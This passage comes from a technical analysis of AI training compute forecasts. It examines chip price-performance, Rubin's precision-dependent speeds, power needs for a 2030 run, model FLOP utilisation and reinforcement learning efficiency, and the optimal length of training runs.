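The newer rate isn't safe to extend that far. It tracks the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips each quarter, which grew only about 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to the B200's generation. Three years of data with one big change of generation are weak evidence of the long-run rate. Performance per dollar also depends on whose costs are counted. Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100 in these data, partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google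 pays its manufacturing partners, while an H100's price includes Nvidia's profit. A forecaster estimating what Google can afford should use the lower price, but a company that rents TPUs from Google also pays Google's margin.

Dean and Nesov make nearly the same assumption about price-performance, at least until 2027. Dean expects the total cost of owning one H100e, which covers more than the price of the chip, to fall from $40,000 in 2024 to $15,000 in 2027, an improvement of 1.39x a year. Dean's 1.35x therefore differs from Nesov's 1.4x mostly because it measures performance per unit of area rather than per dollar.

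### Larger chips and Dean's forecast for Rubin

Dean wrote his forecast before Nvidia published Rubin's final specifications. He expected Rubin to reach 6e15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, six times the speed of an H100 and 2.4 times that of a B200. He attributed the improvement over the B200 to larger dies (a factor of 1.2), a newer TSMC manufacturing process (1.7), and everything else (1.1). These factors multiply to about 2.24, not 2.4, so 5.6e15 FLOP/s would have matched his reasoning better.

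Dean measures chip production in H100-sized pieces of silicon. A Rubin would contain about 2.4 times as much silicon as an H100, so it already counts as 2.4 pieces. To avoid counting the extra silicon twice, he divided the sixfold gain by 2.4, which gave an improvement of 2.5x over three years, or about 1.35x a year.

Without the division, the forecast would include the growth in chip size twice. A gain of 6x in three years is 1.8x a year. Multiplying that by Dean's 1.65x for chip area gives growth of 3x a year in the computing power produced, instead of 2.25x. After three years the forecast would be 2.4 times too high, the same factor by which the chips had grown in size. An analyst who counts whole chips can use the sixfold gain, but then has to allow for a wafer yielding fewer Rubins than H100s.

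Dean credits the 1.35x to a historical trend from Epoch AI, but the Epoch AI trend with this value, a doubling every 2.3 years, describes speed per chip. If chips grew larger over the period, efficiency per unit of area improved more slowly. His comparison of the H100 with Rubin independently supports 1.35x, but only if he was right about Rubin.

His forecast of 6e15 FLOP/s at 16 bits was too high. NVIDIA lists 4e15 for Rubin, a third less. On the H100, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, so his forecast would imply 12e15 at 8 bits, which is too low because Rubin reaches 17.5e15. NVIDIA evidently designed the chip mainly for low-precision arithmetic, since its 8-bit speed is 4.4 times its 16-bit speed.

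If Dean was right about the amount of silicon, Rubin's efficiency per unit of area is 1.7 times the H100's at 16 bits and 3.7 times at 8 bits. Over three years, these gains work out to 1.2x and 1.5x a year. Dean's figure of 1.35x a year is about midway between them, so it is a reasonable average but a poor guide to any run that uses only one precision.

Nvidia's claims for Rubin seem to assume low precision. The company projects that developers will need only a quarter as many Rubins as GB200s to train a 10-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in a month. Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as a GB200 at 16 bits but about 3.5 times as fast at 8 bits, so a fourfold reduction in chips is hard to explain with 16-bit training. The projection comes from the company selling the chips, which notes that the performance may change.

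### What a Rubin is worth in H100-equivalents

Forecasters could convert chips from the B200's generation to H100e without thinking much about precision, because each chip counted as about 2.5 H100e at both 16 and 8 bits. For Rubin, the conversion factor depends almost entirely on the precision.

| Dense peak | H100 | Rubin | One Rubin in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.99e15 FLOP/s | 4e15 FLOP/s | 4.0 |
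| 8-bit | 1.98e15 FLOP/s | 17.5e15 FLOP/s | 8.8 |
| 4-bit | 1.98e15 FLOP/s (its 8-bit speed) | 35e15 FLOP/s | 17.7 |

The H100 doesn't process 4-bit numbers faster than 8-bit ones, so the last row compares Rubin's 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed. Under Epoch AI's 8-bit definition of the H100e, a Rubin counts as 8.8 H100e. Dean's measure, total processing performance (speed times bits), also gives 8.8 from Rubin's 8-bit or 4-bit speed, but 4.0 from its 16-bit speed.

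This will affect counts of the world fleet once Rubins make up a large part of it. Ten million Rubins would add 60 million H100e at the speed Dean expected, 40 million at their actual 16-bit speed, and 88 million at their 8-bit speed. Data that use 8-bit speeds, such as Epoch AI's, will show the fleet growing faster than it does for a developer who still trains with 16-bit numbers.

Converting H100e back to FLOP/s requires the same precision used to calculate the H100e figure. Under Epoch AI's definition, a Rubin is 8.8 H100e. Multiplying that by the usual 1e15 FLOP/s per H100 gives 8.8e15 FLOP/s, which is 2.2 times the correct figure for a 16-bit run and half the correct figure for an 8-bit run.

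Mixed runs make this harder, because a small amount of 16-bit work slows a Rubin down much more than it slows an H100. If 80% of the operations use 8 bits and 20% use 16, the 16-bit operations take up just over half of a Rubin's time. The effective peak is then about 10e15 FLOP/s, compared with 17.5e15 if every operation used 8 bits. To forecast a run on Rubins, an analyst therefore needs to know roughly how much of the work the developer can move to 8 bits, which is a guess for future runs.

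### The power for a training run in 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis estimates the electricity that a run of 2e29 FLOP would need in 2030. The calculation includes both an efficiency trend and a change in numerical precision.

It starts with Llama 3.1 405B. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Servers and networking roughly double that, and cooling and power distribution add another fifth, for a total of about 1,700 watts per chip. The 16,000 chips that trained the model therefore needed about 27 megawatts. Epoch AI then makes four adjustments:

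- Training compute grows 4.1x a year for six years, which makes the run 5,000 times as large.
- Chips do 1.28x more FLOP/s per watt each year, which divides the power by 4.
- Developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which divides it by 2.
- Runs get 20% longer each year, which spreads the work over more time and divides the power by 3.

The result is

5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200 times the power of Llama 3.1, or about 6 gigawatts.

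Most of the rounding raises the power estimate. Six years at 1.28x a year is 4.4x, not 4x, and six years at 4.1x a year is 4,750x, not 5,000x. With unrounded numbers, the estimate is 4.9 gigawatts. The calculation also assumes that utilisation and the overhead for cooling and servers are the same as for Llama 3.1.

Epoch AI lists the gain from better chips separately from the gain from shorter numbers. Separating them is correct only if the 1.28x describes chips at a constant precision. If the trend compared old chips at 16 bits with new ones at 8 bits, it would already include the gain from shorter numbers, and the extra division by 2 would count that gain twice, making the estimate half of what it should be.

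Epoch AI probably avoided this double counting. It derived the 1.28x from an expanded version of its earlier work, which found that efficiency at a constant 32 bits grew 1.26x a year, almost the same rate. The mistake is easier to make with other trends. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it put growth in raw operations per second at only about 20% a year and said that tensor cores and shorter number formats had brought further gains. Anyone who measures total progress, including those gains, and then adds a factor for the next change of format has to be sure that the total doesn't already include that change.

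EPRI's white paper assumes that efficiency will improve 33% a year from better chips alone, or 52% a year if developers also switch to 8-bit training over the next five years. Over that period, these rates compound to about 4x and 8x. A reader who takes the 52% rate from the summary and then doubles the result for 8-bit training counts the gain from that switch twice, and gets about 16x and half the power demand that EPRI's assumptions imply.

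The same thing can happen with specifications. From an H100 at 16 bits to a Rubin at 8 bits, peak speed rises about 17.5-fold. An analyst can split this into 4x for the better chip at 16 bits and 4.4x for the switch to 8 bits on Rubin, or into 2x for the switch on the H100 and 8.8x for the better chip at 8 bits. Both splits are correct, but multiplying the 8.8x for the chip from one by the 4.4x for the switch from the other gives 39x, more than double the real gain.

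Rubin's specifications also provide a check on Epoch AI's estimate of 6 gigawatts for the 2030 run. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubins, or 2,500 watts for each. If that includes cooling and all other equipment, a Rubin at 8 bits does about 12 times as many FLOP/s per watt as an H100 at 16 bits. Epoch AI assumed an 8x improvement by 2030, with 4x from better chips and 2x from the switch to 8 bits. With Rubins instead of the chips Epoch AI assumed, and everything else the same, the run would need about 3.8 gigawatts.

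That figure depends on the switch to 8 bits. At 16 bits, a Rubin delivers only about 2.7 times as many FLOP/s per watt as an H100, and the same run would need about 17 gigawatts. Most of the improvement that Epoch AI expected from six years of better chips has so far come from faster 8-bit arithmetic. A run that mixed the two precisions would need between 3.8 and 17 gigawatts. Nvidia's figure of 40,000 chips is also for a data centre designed to its own specifications, and older buildings would probably hold fewer.

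In joint work with EPRI, Epoch AI later forecast that the largest runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The range is wide mainly because, once developers can't make runs much longer, they may either build larger clusters to keep training compute on its trend or accept slower growth.

Similarly, EPRI points out that developers may use the extra speed of 8-bit precision to do larger training runs instead of saving power. In that case, switching to 8-bit training would raise the training compute in a forecast without changing the power demand, so dividing the power by 2 would be wrong even if an analyst had counted the switch only once.

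## Utilisation: how much of the chips' speed a run uses

After the chips' peak speed, the formula needs the utilisation U. Its full name is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), a ratio that Google researchers introduced in 2022 with their language model PaLM. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines it as

MFU = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ peak FLOP/s.

Engineers know the operations per token in advance, so they only have to time the run. Several other measurements are also called utilisation, and they usually give higher numbers.

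Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts every operation the chips perform, including repeated ones. Training produces large intermediate results, which the chips need again to calculate changes to the parameters. If memory is short, developers discard these results and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of them repeats the prediction step, which takes two of the six operations per parameter and token. The chips then perform eight operations instead of six, so HFU is a third higher than MFU. Google reported an HFU of 57.8% and an MFU of 46.2% for PaLM, so an analyst who used the HFU in the formula would overstate the run's compute by a quarter. The gap nearly disappears if developers recalculate only a few results. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) reports 56.3% MFU and 57.0% HFU for a trillion-parameter model trained this way.

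Monitoring software often reports a chip as busy whenever it is running a program, even one that mostly waits for data. This measure can stay high while MFU falls, and power draw stops tracking MFU closely once memory becomes the bottleneck. The software that assigns chips to jobs shows even less about how well they are used. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA robotics run in which a forgotten debugging option left the tensor cores of 256 H100s idle for most of each step. Removing the option raised utilisation 2.5-fold, but all 256 chips had been assigned to the job throughout.

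MFU also leaves out the time when a run makes no progress. Engineers account for that time separately with goodput, the share of calendar time spent on training steps whose results are kept in the finished model. If T in the formula is calendar time, U must be average MFU multiplied by goodput.

### What lowers utilisation

Some of the loss occurs even under ideal conditions. Pedersen and colleagues had an H100 multiply large matrices without interruption. Limits on power and heat kept its clock at an average of 1,352 MHz, while the published peak is based on 1,830 MHz. A run that did nothing but multiply matrices at that average clock speed would therefore reach at most about 74% of the published peak.

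Communication between chips lowers utilisation further. The chips in a large run hold different parts of the model or work on different data, so they constantly exchange results. Reflection AI, a start-up, trained its model Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300s, the version of the B300 that comes in complete racks. Each chip can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others in its rack, but only about 0.05 terabytes a second with chips in other racks. Developers try to avoid the delay by sending data while the chips calculate, but the two tasks compete for the same hardware. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one minor calculation occupied so much of each chip that transfers had to wait, and a more efficient version shortened every step by 10%. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, found that overlapping communication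 with calculation can lose more time than it saves.

Memory traffic is a particular problem for mixture-of-experts models. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token. The chips must store and update all 501 billion, while MFU includes only the arithmetic for the 23.4 billion. In early tests by Tao and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, training slowed as they added parameters, although the useful work per token hardly changed.

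If a model is too large for one group of chips, developers can split its layers into successive stages, like an assembly line. The last stage has nothing to do until the first data arrive, and the first stage runs out of work before the last one finishes. With p stages and m batches of data, the idle share in the simplest schedule is

(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1).

Eight stages and 32 batches leave the chips idle 18% of the time. More batches or a cleverer schedule reduce the loss.

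Failures affect both MFU and goodput. Beam's pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, took 21.9 days and restarted 103 times, about once every five hours. A typical restart took ten minutes, and the chips then took another 50 minutes to get back to 95% of their previous speed. This slow recovery reduced the average MFU from 21% to 18%. Goodput was 77%, partly because Reflection AI used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. In the last fifth of the run, goodput rose to 92% after engineers fixed several causes of lost time.

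The effective utilisation over the whole period was therefore 0.18 × 0.77, or about 14%. With the GB300's 16-bit peak of 2.25e15 FLOP/s,

C = 6,144 × 2.25e15 × 0.14 × 1.89e6 ≈ 3.7e24 FLOP.

The rule of six gives 3.3e24 FLOP for Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens, about 10% less. Using the steady MFU of 21% would give 5.5e24. The common assumption of 40% would give 1.05e25, which is about three times too high and would put Beam's pretraining just over the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP.

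A forecaster who starts from installed chips should also allow for spares. Reflection AI used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for the run and kept the other eight for lower-priority work and to replace any that failed, so a ninth of the installed chips did not contribute.

### Measured values

The usual assumption of about 40% fits the large runs that developers described between 2022 and 2024. PaLM reached 46% on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips. ByteDance reported 55% for a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs with its training system MegaScale. Meta measured 38–43% for Llama 3.1 405B. All three were dense models trained with 16-bit numbers.

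Disclosures from 2026 vary more. One of them, *ZGCM-1* (2026), describes an open model for mathematics and search. The table gives MFU relative to the chip's peak 16-bit speed, even for runs that used 8-bit numbers.

| Run | Chips | Precision | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 6,144 TPU v4 | 16-bit | 46% |
| MegaScale, 175B model | 12,288 GPUs | 16-bit | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192–16,384 H100s | 16-bit | 38–43% |
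| ZGCM-1 | H100s | mostly 8-bit | about 60% |
| Olmo-core test, 1.2T model | 512 B300s | mostly 8-bit | about 38% |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300s | 16-bit | 21% steady, 18% average |

The Olmo-core result, from Tao and colleagues, is the least comparable to a real run. It comes from a benchmark that sent tokens to experts at random, and a trained model can distribute them less evenly. Beam is the best evidence for a large mixture-of-experts run on recent chips, but it is a young company's first open model. Leading developers have more experience and probably achieve higher utilisation, though they rarely publish their figures.

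Ordinary research jobs use less of their chips' speed than the best-known runs. In data from Pedersen and colleagues, 608 training jobs by one research group averaged 25% utilisation on H100s. The nine jobs with 5,888 chips averaged 14%, while those with 1,024 averaged 35%. The jobs trained different models, so this doesn't show how much utilisation falls as the number of chips grows. Across a set of NVIDIA's internal clusters, measured MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35–50% that the company considers healthy.

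Reported MFU can also be wrong, because it depends on counting the operations correctly. One mixture-of-experts job on 288 chips had a reported MFU of 54%, apparently among the best in the fleet. The software had assumed that the experts processed much larger inputs than they did, and the corrected figure was 18%. Pedersen and colleagues found such errors by comparing MFU with counters on the chips that record how often the tensor cores are active.

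Reported MFU also depends on which operations developers count. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) includes attention, which the rule of six omits and which takes more operations per token as texts get longer. Reflection AI leaves it out, which makes a difference of only about 2% in Beam's pretraining but a larger one when the model trains on long documents. Beam's reported MFU fell to 13.7% with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and to 7.7% with 512,000, probably in part because attention wasn't counted.

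### The same work against an 8-bit peak

ZGCM-1's developers report a speed of about 585 trillion operations per second on each H100. That is about 60% of the chip's peak at 16-bit precision, or 30% at 8-bit precision, where the peak is twice as high.

Either percentage gives the right training compute if the analyst multiplies it by the peak it came from. Multiplying the 60% by the 8-bit peak doubles the result. On Rubin, the same mistake would multiply it by 4.4. A Rubin running at 40% of its 8-bit peak would have an MFU of 175% by the 16-bit standard, so that standard will make little sense for 8-bit runs on this chip.

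Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training would lower utilisation even if everyone measured 8-bit runs against the 8-bit peak, because shorter numbers reduce the time spent on arithmetic more than the time spent waiting. Suppose a run has an MFU of 40% at 16 bits. Out of every 100 seconds, the arithmetic would take 40 at peak speed, and the other 60 are lost. If 8-bit numbers halve the 40 seconds and leave the 60 unchanged, the same work takes 80 seconds. The run is 1.25 times as fast, but its MFU against the 8-bit peak is 25% (20/80). Some of the waiting usually shrinks too, since 8-bit numbers take up half the memory. The developers of ZGCM-1 attribute a 1.5x speed-up to 8-bit training.

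Pedersen and colleagues observed a run that apparently gained no speed from lower precision. It used 6,144 GB200s and a mixture of 16-, 8- and 4-bit numbers. When its engineers switched to 16 bits only, as they sometimes did to find faults, the operations per second stayed about the same. MFU rose during these periods, but only because the peak speed in its denominator was lower. This was one run, and debugging periods may not be typical. Still, a forecaster who doubles P because developers will switch to 8 bits should usually lower U at the same time.

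### Reinforcement learning

The figures so far are for training on existing text. Developers then improve many models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. During RL, the chips spend most of their time generating the attempts, which uses little of their arithmetic speed.

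When a model learns from existing text, the chips process many tokens at once and use each parameter many times after loading it from memory. When it generates text, it needs each token before it can calculate the next, so the chips have to load the parameters again for every step. Memory bandwidth then limits the speed. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates the effect for a model that serves 64 requests at a time on Nvidia's H20. The work requires about 11 operations for each byte loaded, while the chip could do 74. Even at 80% of the memory bandwidth, therefore,

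MFU = 0.8 × 11 ÷ 74 ≈ 12%.

An H100 has a much higher ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth, roughly 275 operations per byte at 16 bits, so the same work would use only about 3% of its peak speed. Serving more requests at once raises that percentage. Dean assumes 10% for serving finished models to users.

Uneven answer lengths reduce utilisation further. In the simplest form of RL, training can't continue until the model has finished the longest answer in the batch. In an example from *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026), each chip's speed fell from 13.7 trillion operations per second to 0.11 trillion as the last answers finished. Even the higher speed would be only 1.4% of an H100's 16-bit peak. In one step that *History Rhymes* (2025) examined, the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

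Generation takes up a large share of the time in all the published measurements:

- *RollPacker* (2025) reports 71% for generation on one task, 7% for scoring and 22% for updating the model.
- *History Rhymes* reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens or more, the share exceeded 95%.
- *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier results of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%.

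Converting these shares of time into an overall MFU requires assumptions. If updates run at 40% MFU and generation at 5%, RollPacker's shares give an average of about 12%, leaving out scoring. If generation takes 91% of the time and updates take the rest, the average is about 8%.

Reported MFU figures for RL can hide this. *Planner-R1* (2025) explains that the MFU from verL, a widely used program for RL, covers only the updates. A developer could truthfully report verL's figure of 40% for a run in which the chips spent four-fifths of their time generating text at an MFU of a few percent. Reflection AI published MFU for Beam's earlier stages but not for its RL.

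Developers can avoid much of the waiting by letting some chips generate text while others update the model. Beam's RL did this on about 10,500 GB300s. It still needed 3.9 to 5.4 generating chips for every training chip, so about 80–84% of the chips generated text.

Low utilisation in RL could lower forecasts noticeably. In his budget for 2026, Dean allocates 60% of the compute for training runs to post-training, which he expects to be largely RL, but he applies the same utilisation to pretraining and post-training. If pretraining ran at 40% and post-training at 12%, the average would be 23%, and the same chips would perform about 40% fewer operations than at a uniform 40%.

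### GPT-4 and the limits of a known total

Even a reliable estimate of a run's compute and chips doesn't reveal its utilisation. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov gives about 24,000 A100s for GPT-4, each with a 16-bit peak of 3e14 FLOP/s, and a total of 2e25 FLOP. The formula then fixes only the product of utilisation and time:

U × T = 2e25 ÷ (24,000 × 3e14) ≈ 2.8e6 seconds, or 32 days.

At full speed, the run would have taken 32 days, so it could have taken 100 days at 32% utilisation or 80 days at 40%. Dean puts the training at three months, which would mean about 35%. Only independent evidence of the dates or the utilisation could show which pair is right. The chip count is also uncertain. Nesov mentions estimates from 20,000 to 25,000, and with 20,000 chips the run would need 39 days at full speed.

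Combining 40% utilisation from one estimate with 100 days from another would give 2.5e25 FLOP, a quarter too much, even though both inputs look reasonable. The choice of pair also affects forecasts, because someone who believes GPT-4 took 80 days at 40% would expect less room to raise utilisation in later runs, but more room to make them longer, than someone who believes it took 100 days at 32%.

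Dean assumes 40% utilisation in his projection of the leading company's compute, but 30% in his table of its yearly budget. The higher value gives a third more compute from the same chips, but for the run he expects to end in early 2027, both estimates round to 2e28 FLOP.

Utilisation is among the less uncertain inputs for large pretraining runs. The averages in the table above range from 18% for Beam to about 60% for ZGCM-1, a factor of a little over three, and the dense 16-bit runs differ by a factor of less than 1.5. By comparison, Epoch AI's range for the number of chips available to one run in 2030 spans a factor of 20. Forecasters who expect RL to use most of the compute need a wider range for utilisation, but there is little public data to base it on.

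## Training length and what counts as one run

The last factor in the formula is T, the time the chips spend on a run. With the same chips and utilisation, a year-long run does four times as much computation as a three-month run, and the run lengths forecasters assume differ by about that much.

Nesov uses the shortest times. In *Slowdown After 2028*, he assumes 3.5 months at 40% utilisation and counts only pretraining. He shortened this to three months in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), where he also switched to 8-bit numbers. For the largest models of 2026 he has about 200,000 H100s in mind, which gives

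200,000 × 2e15 × 0.4 × 7.9e6 ≈ 1.3e27 FLOP.

A full year on those chips would give about 5e27.

In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI allowed for training runs of two to nine months. It expected runs near the long end if chips and algorithms stopped improving, and near the short end if they improved faster. One of its estimates falls outside this range, because a 2e29 FLOP run at a 5-gigawatt site would take over 300 days.

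In Dean's scenario, the leading company trains one model from April 2026 to March 2027, about a year. The two runs before it take about eight months each. His totals include post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a finished product.

| Forecast | Training length | Compute relative to a 3.5-month run |
|---|---|---|
| Nesov, 2025 | 3.5 months | 1 |
| Nesov, 2026 | 3 months | 0.9 |
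| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2–9 months | 0.6–2.6 |
| Dean, run ending February 2026 | about 8 months | 2.3 |
| Dean, run ending March 2027 | about 12 months | 3.4 |

### How fast runs have been getting longer

Training runs have become longer over time, so a forecaster can extend the trend instead of picking a fixed length. Epoch AI measured this trend using 38 leading language models released since 2020 for which it had estimates of training time. A model counted as leading if it was among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training time against publication date and found that training time grew 1.4x a year. Repeating the fit on random resamples of the data gave a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x.

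Epoch AI has published several other rates, which vary with the models and years it studied. Its 2024 analysis used 1.2x a year for notable models since 2010, and one of its researchers later gave about 1.3x for notable models over the past decade. When Epoch AI split the growth of training compute into its causes, it found that training time grew 1.53x a year. These rates compound to give very different run lengths by 2030. The table applies each rate to a run as long as that of Llama 3.1 405B, which took 72 days in 2024.

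| Sample | Growth per year | Length after six years |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models since 2010 | 1.2x | 7 months |
| Notable models over the past decade | about 1.3x | 11 months |
| Leading language models since 2020 | 1.4x | 18 months |
| Leading models since about 2018 | 1.53x | 30 months |

Few people expect a run of 30 months. Methods and chips improve so quickly that a developer who started such a run would probably lose to one who started later.

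### The longest useful run

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) turned this argument into a formula. A developer that has to finish a model by a fixed date can either start early with today's chips or wait, buy better ones and train for a shorter time.

Let the computing power that the developer could start with grow at rate g a year, and let the run last L years. Starting L years before the deadline means starting with less computing power, by a factor of e^(−gL), than the developer could buy on the deadline itself. If it keeps the same chips throughout, the total is

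compute = constant × L × e^(−gL).

The slope of this curve is proportional to 1 − gL, so the total is largest at

L = 1/g.

If a training run has length L and the available computing power grows at rate g, starting the run slightly earlier lengthens it in proportion to 1/L but reduces its computing power in proportion to g. An earlier start is therefore worthwhile only while L is below 1/g.

Here g is a continuous rate, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If only chips improve, and a given budget buys 1.4x as much computing power each year, g is ln 1.4 ≈ 0.34 and the best training length is about three years. Algorithms also improve, which reduces the compute needed for the same result each year, by 3x in Epoch AI's central estimate, with a range from 2x to 6x. If the developer has to choose its algorithm at the start, algorithmic progress is another reason to wait, and its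 rate is added to the rate for chips. Budgets have also been growing, and Nesov estimates that the cost of the largest training systems rises 2.35x a year.

| What improves while the developer waits | g | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (1.4x a year) | 0.34 | 3 years |
| Chips and algorithms (3x) | 1.44 | 8.4 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets (2.35x) | 2.29 | 5.2 months |

Once algorithms are included, the quantity at its maximum is no longer plain FLOP but effective compute, which also gives credit for better methods.

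Epoch AI uses 1.35x for chips and gets a limit of 8.6 months if budgets don't grow, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the longest training runs keep lengthening by 1.4x a year, the trend Epoch AI uses, they reach that limit in May 2027, though the interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029.

The limit is soft because effective compute changes fairly slowly with run length near the optimum. If growing budgets are no reason to wait, the best length is 8.4 months, and a twelve-month run still achieves 93% of the maximum effective compute and a 3.5-month run 75%. If they are a reason to wait, the best length is 5.2 months, and the twelve-month run achieves 63% and the 3.5-month run 93%. Dean's year is therefore close to optimal only in the first case.

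### What the formula leaves out

An expected budget increase is a reason to delay a training run only if the developer can't add chips during the run. A developer that can add them can start now and spend the new money when it arrives. Epoch AI thinks adding chips mid-run is possible with some engineering effort, so it leaves budgets out of its main estimate.

Leaving out growing budgets completely seems to go slightly too far. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer keeps buying chips during the run but can't change its algorithm. With their 2022 growth rates, the best length is 10.2 months, compared with 6.5 months if the developer can't add chips and about 15 months if budgets don't grow at all. Solving the same equation with the rates in the table above gives about seven months. The limit stays below 8.4 months because much of the computing power arrives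 late in the run, and all of it is used with an algorithm that was current at the start.

Developers can sometimes change the algorithm during a run too. If they could adopt every improvement this way, algorithmic progress would be no reason to delay starting, and the limit would move back towards three years. But some changes, such as a new network architecture, usually require restarting the run.

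Other omissions make the limit less exact. New chips come out every one or two years, not continuously, so waiting three months often doesn't provide a better chip. The formula also treats chips as worthless after the run, although their owner can use them for the next model. A company that rents a small part of a large cloud has a strong reason to wait and then train briefly on many more chips. Sevilla and colleagues don't expect their formula to apply in that case. They also think uncertainty and hardware failures make shorter runs more attractive.

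Developers don't seem to choose training lengths this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, from a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI and Harvard students, tested the formula on 95 past runs. The longest had taken six months, so nearly all of the proposed limits held. But the average run used a type of GPU that was already 2.5 years old, which is odd if developers time their runs to get the best hardware. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said progress was too hard to predict for such planning. They also claimed that OpenAI had lengthened GPT-4's training by changing hardware partway through.

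Sevilla and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that the limit can hold even if nobody does the calculation. If many companies start runs at different times, the company whose run is closest to the best length will tend to release the largest model. An Epoch AI researcher who replied to the critique agreed that developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and customers they lose by releasing late, but still expected a limit of about a year. The formula is probably more useful as a rough ceiling than as a prediction of what any company will do, and a ceiling of about a year doesn't rule out any of the three forecasts.

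### Slower growth once runs stop getting longer

Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that third would disappear if runs stopped getting longer. In Epoch AI's breakdown, the number of chips grew 1.69x a year and the speed of each chip 1.41x, which together give 2.4x a year. The rest of the growth came from longer training and slightly better utilisation.

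Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, an earlier version of the analysis, measured the effect differently. It calculated how much compute each leading model would have received if all its chips had run for exactly one year. Actual training compute grew 4.8x a year, but the one-year figure grew only 3.2x. That lower estimate is based on 19 models, and its interval of 2.3x to 4.3x is compatible with the 2.4x from the breakdown.

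Developers could make up for the loss by adding chips faster, either by building larger clusters or by training one model across several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. But according to Epoch AI, the computing power behind the largest runs was already growing slightly faster than the world's stock of Nvidia chips, at 2.4x a year against 2.3x. The largest run can grow much faster than the stock only by using a larger share of it each year, which can't continue indefinitely. The world's stock has since grown faster than 2.3x a year, which leaves developers more room than Epoch AI assumed.

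The argument applies most strongly to forecasts that extend compute growth of four or five times a year well past 2027. Lengthening a run from 100 days to 8.6 months multiplies its compute by 2.6, and developers can do that only once. The argument applies less to Epoch AI's forecast of 2e29 FLOP for 2030, which assumes that runs lengthen by 20% a year and reach only about seven months, below the limit. The remaining growth, about 3.4x a year, has to come from more chips, faster chips and shorter number formats.

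### Where a run begins and ends

Much of the difference between Nesov's 3.5 months and Dean's year comes from what each counts as the run. Nesov counts only pretraining. Dean also counts post-training, mostly RL, and gives it 60% of the training compute for 2026, leaving 40% for pretraining. If the stages ran one after the other on the same chips, pretraining would take a little under five months of Dean's year. For 2024, Dean assumes four months.

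Dean lists synthetic data and research experiments separately from training runs. Synthetic data is text that an existing model writes for another model to learn from. His budget for 2026 shows how much the boundary matters:

| What counts as the run | Share of the company's compute in 2026 | Relative to pretraining alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 16% | 1 |
| Pretraining and post-training | 40% | 2.5 |
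| The same, plus synthetic data | 60% | 3.8 |
| The same, plus research experiments | 66% | 4.1 |

These are shares of chip time. The differences in FLOP are smaller, because RL and text generation run chips at a lower fraction of their peak speed. In a note, Dean puts utilisation at 35% for pretraining and 20% for post-training, although his yearly budget uses 30% for both. At 35% and 20%, pretraining takes 40% of the chip time but accounts for 54% of the FLOP.

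The end of a run can be as unclear as its contents. In Dean's scenario, the company does no large pretraining run in 2027 and keeps training the model it built in 2026. It uses another 1e28 FLOP to train the next version, Agent-3, and 1e28 more for Agent-4. An analyst could count three runs, the largest using 2e28 FLOP, or one run of 4e28 FLOP that lasts about 20 months. Real companies may reuse models in a similar way. Nesov guesses that the pretrained model behind OpenAI's GPT-4o was also the basis for o3 and GPT-5.1.

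### The estimate for Grok 4

xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, is the largest known training run in a summary by Epoch AI, at about 5e26 FLOP. Newer models have probably exceeded it, but their developers haven't published the figures. Grok 4 is also an early case in which RL may have taken as much chip time as pretraining. xAI said that it used ten times as much computing power on RL as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Its launch presentation suggested, somewhat ambiguously, that Grok 4 had the same amount of pretraining as Grok 3 and about as much RL again.

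Using "as much" compute for RL as for pretraining could mean the same chip time or the same number of operations. Nesov puts Grok 3's pretraining at about 3e26 FLOP. If RL took the same chip time at 12% utilisation instead of 40%, it added about 0.9e26, for a total of roughly 4e26. If it took the same number of operations, the total is 6e26. Epoch AI's figure of 5e26 is halfway between the two. Counting only pretraining gives 3e26.

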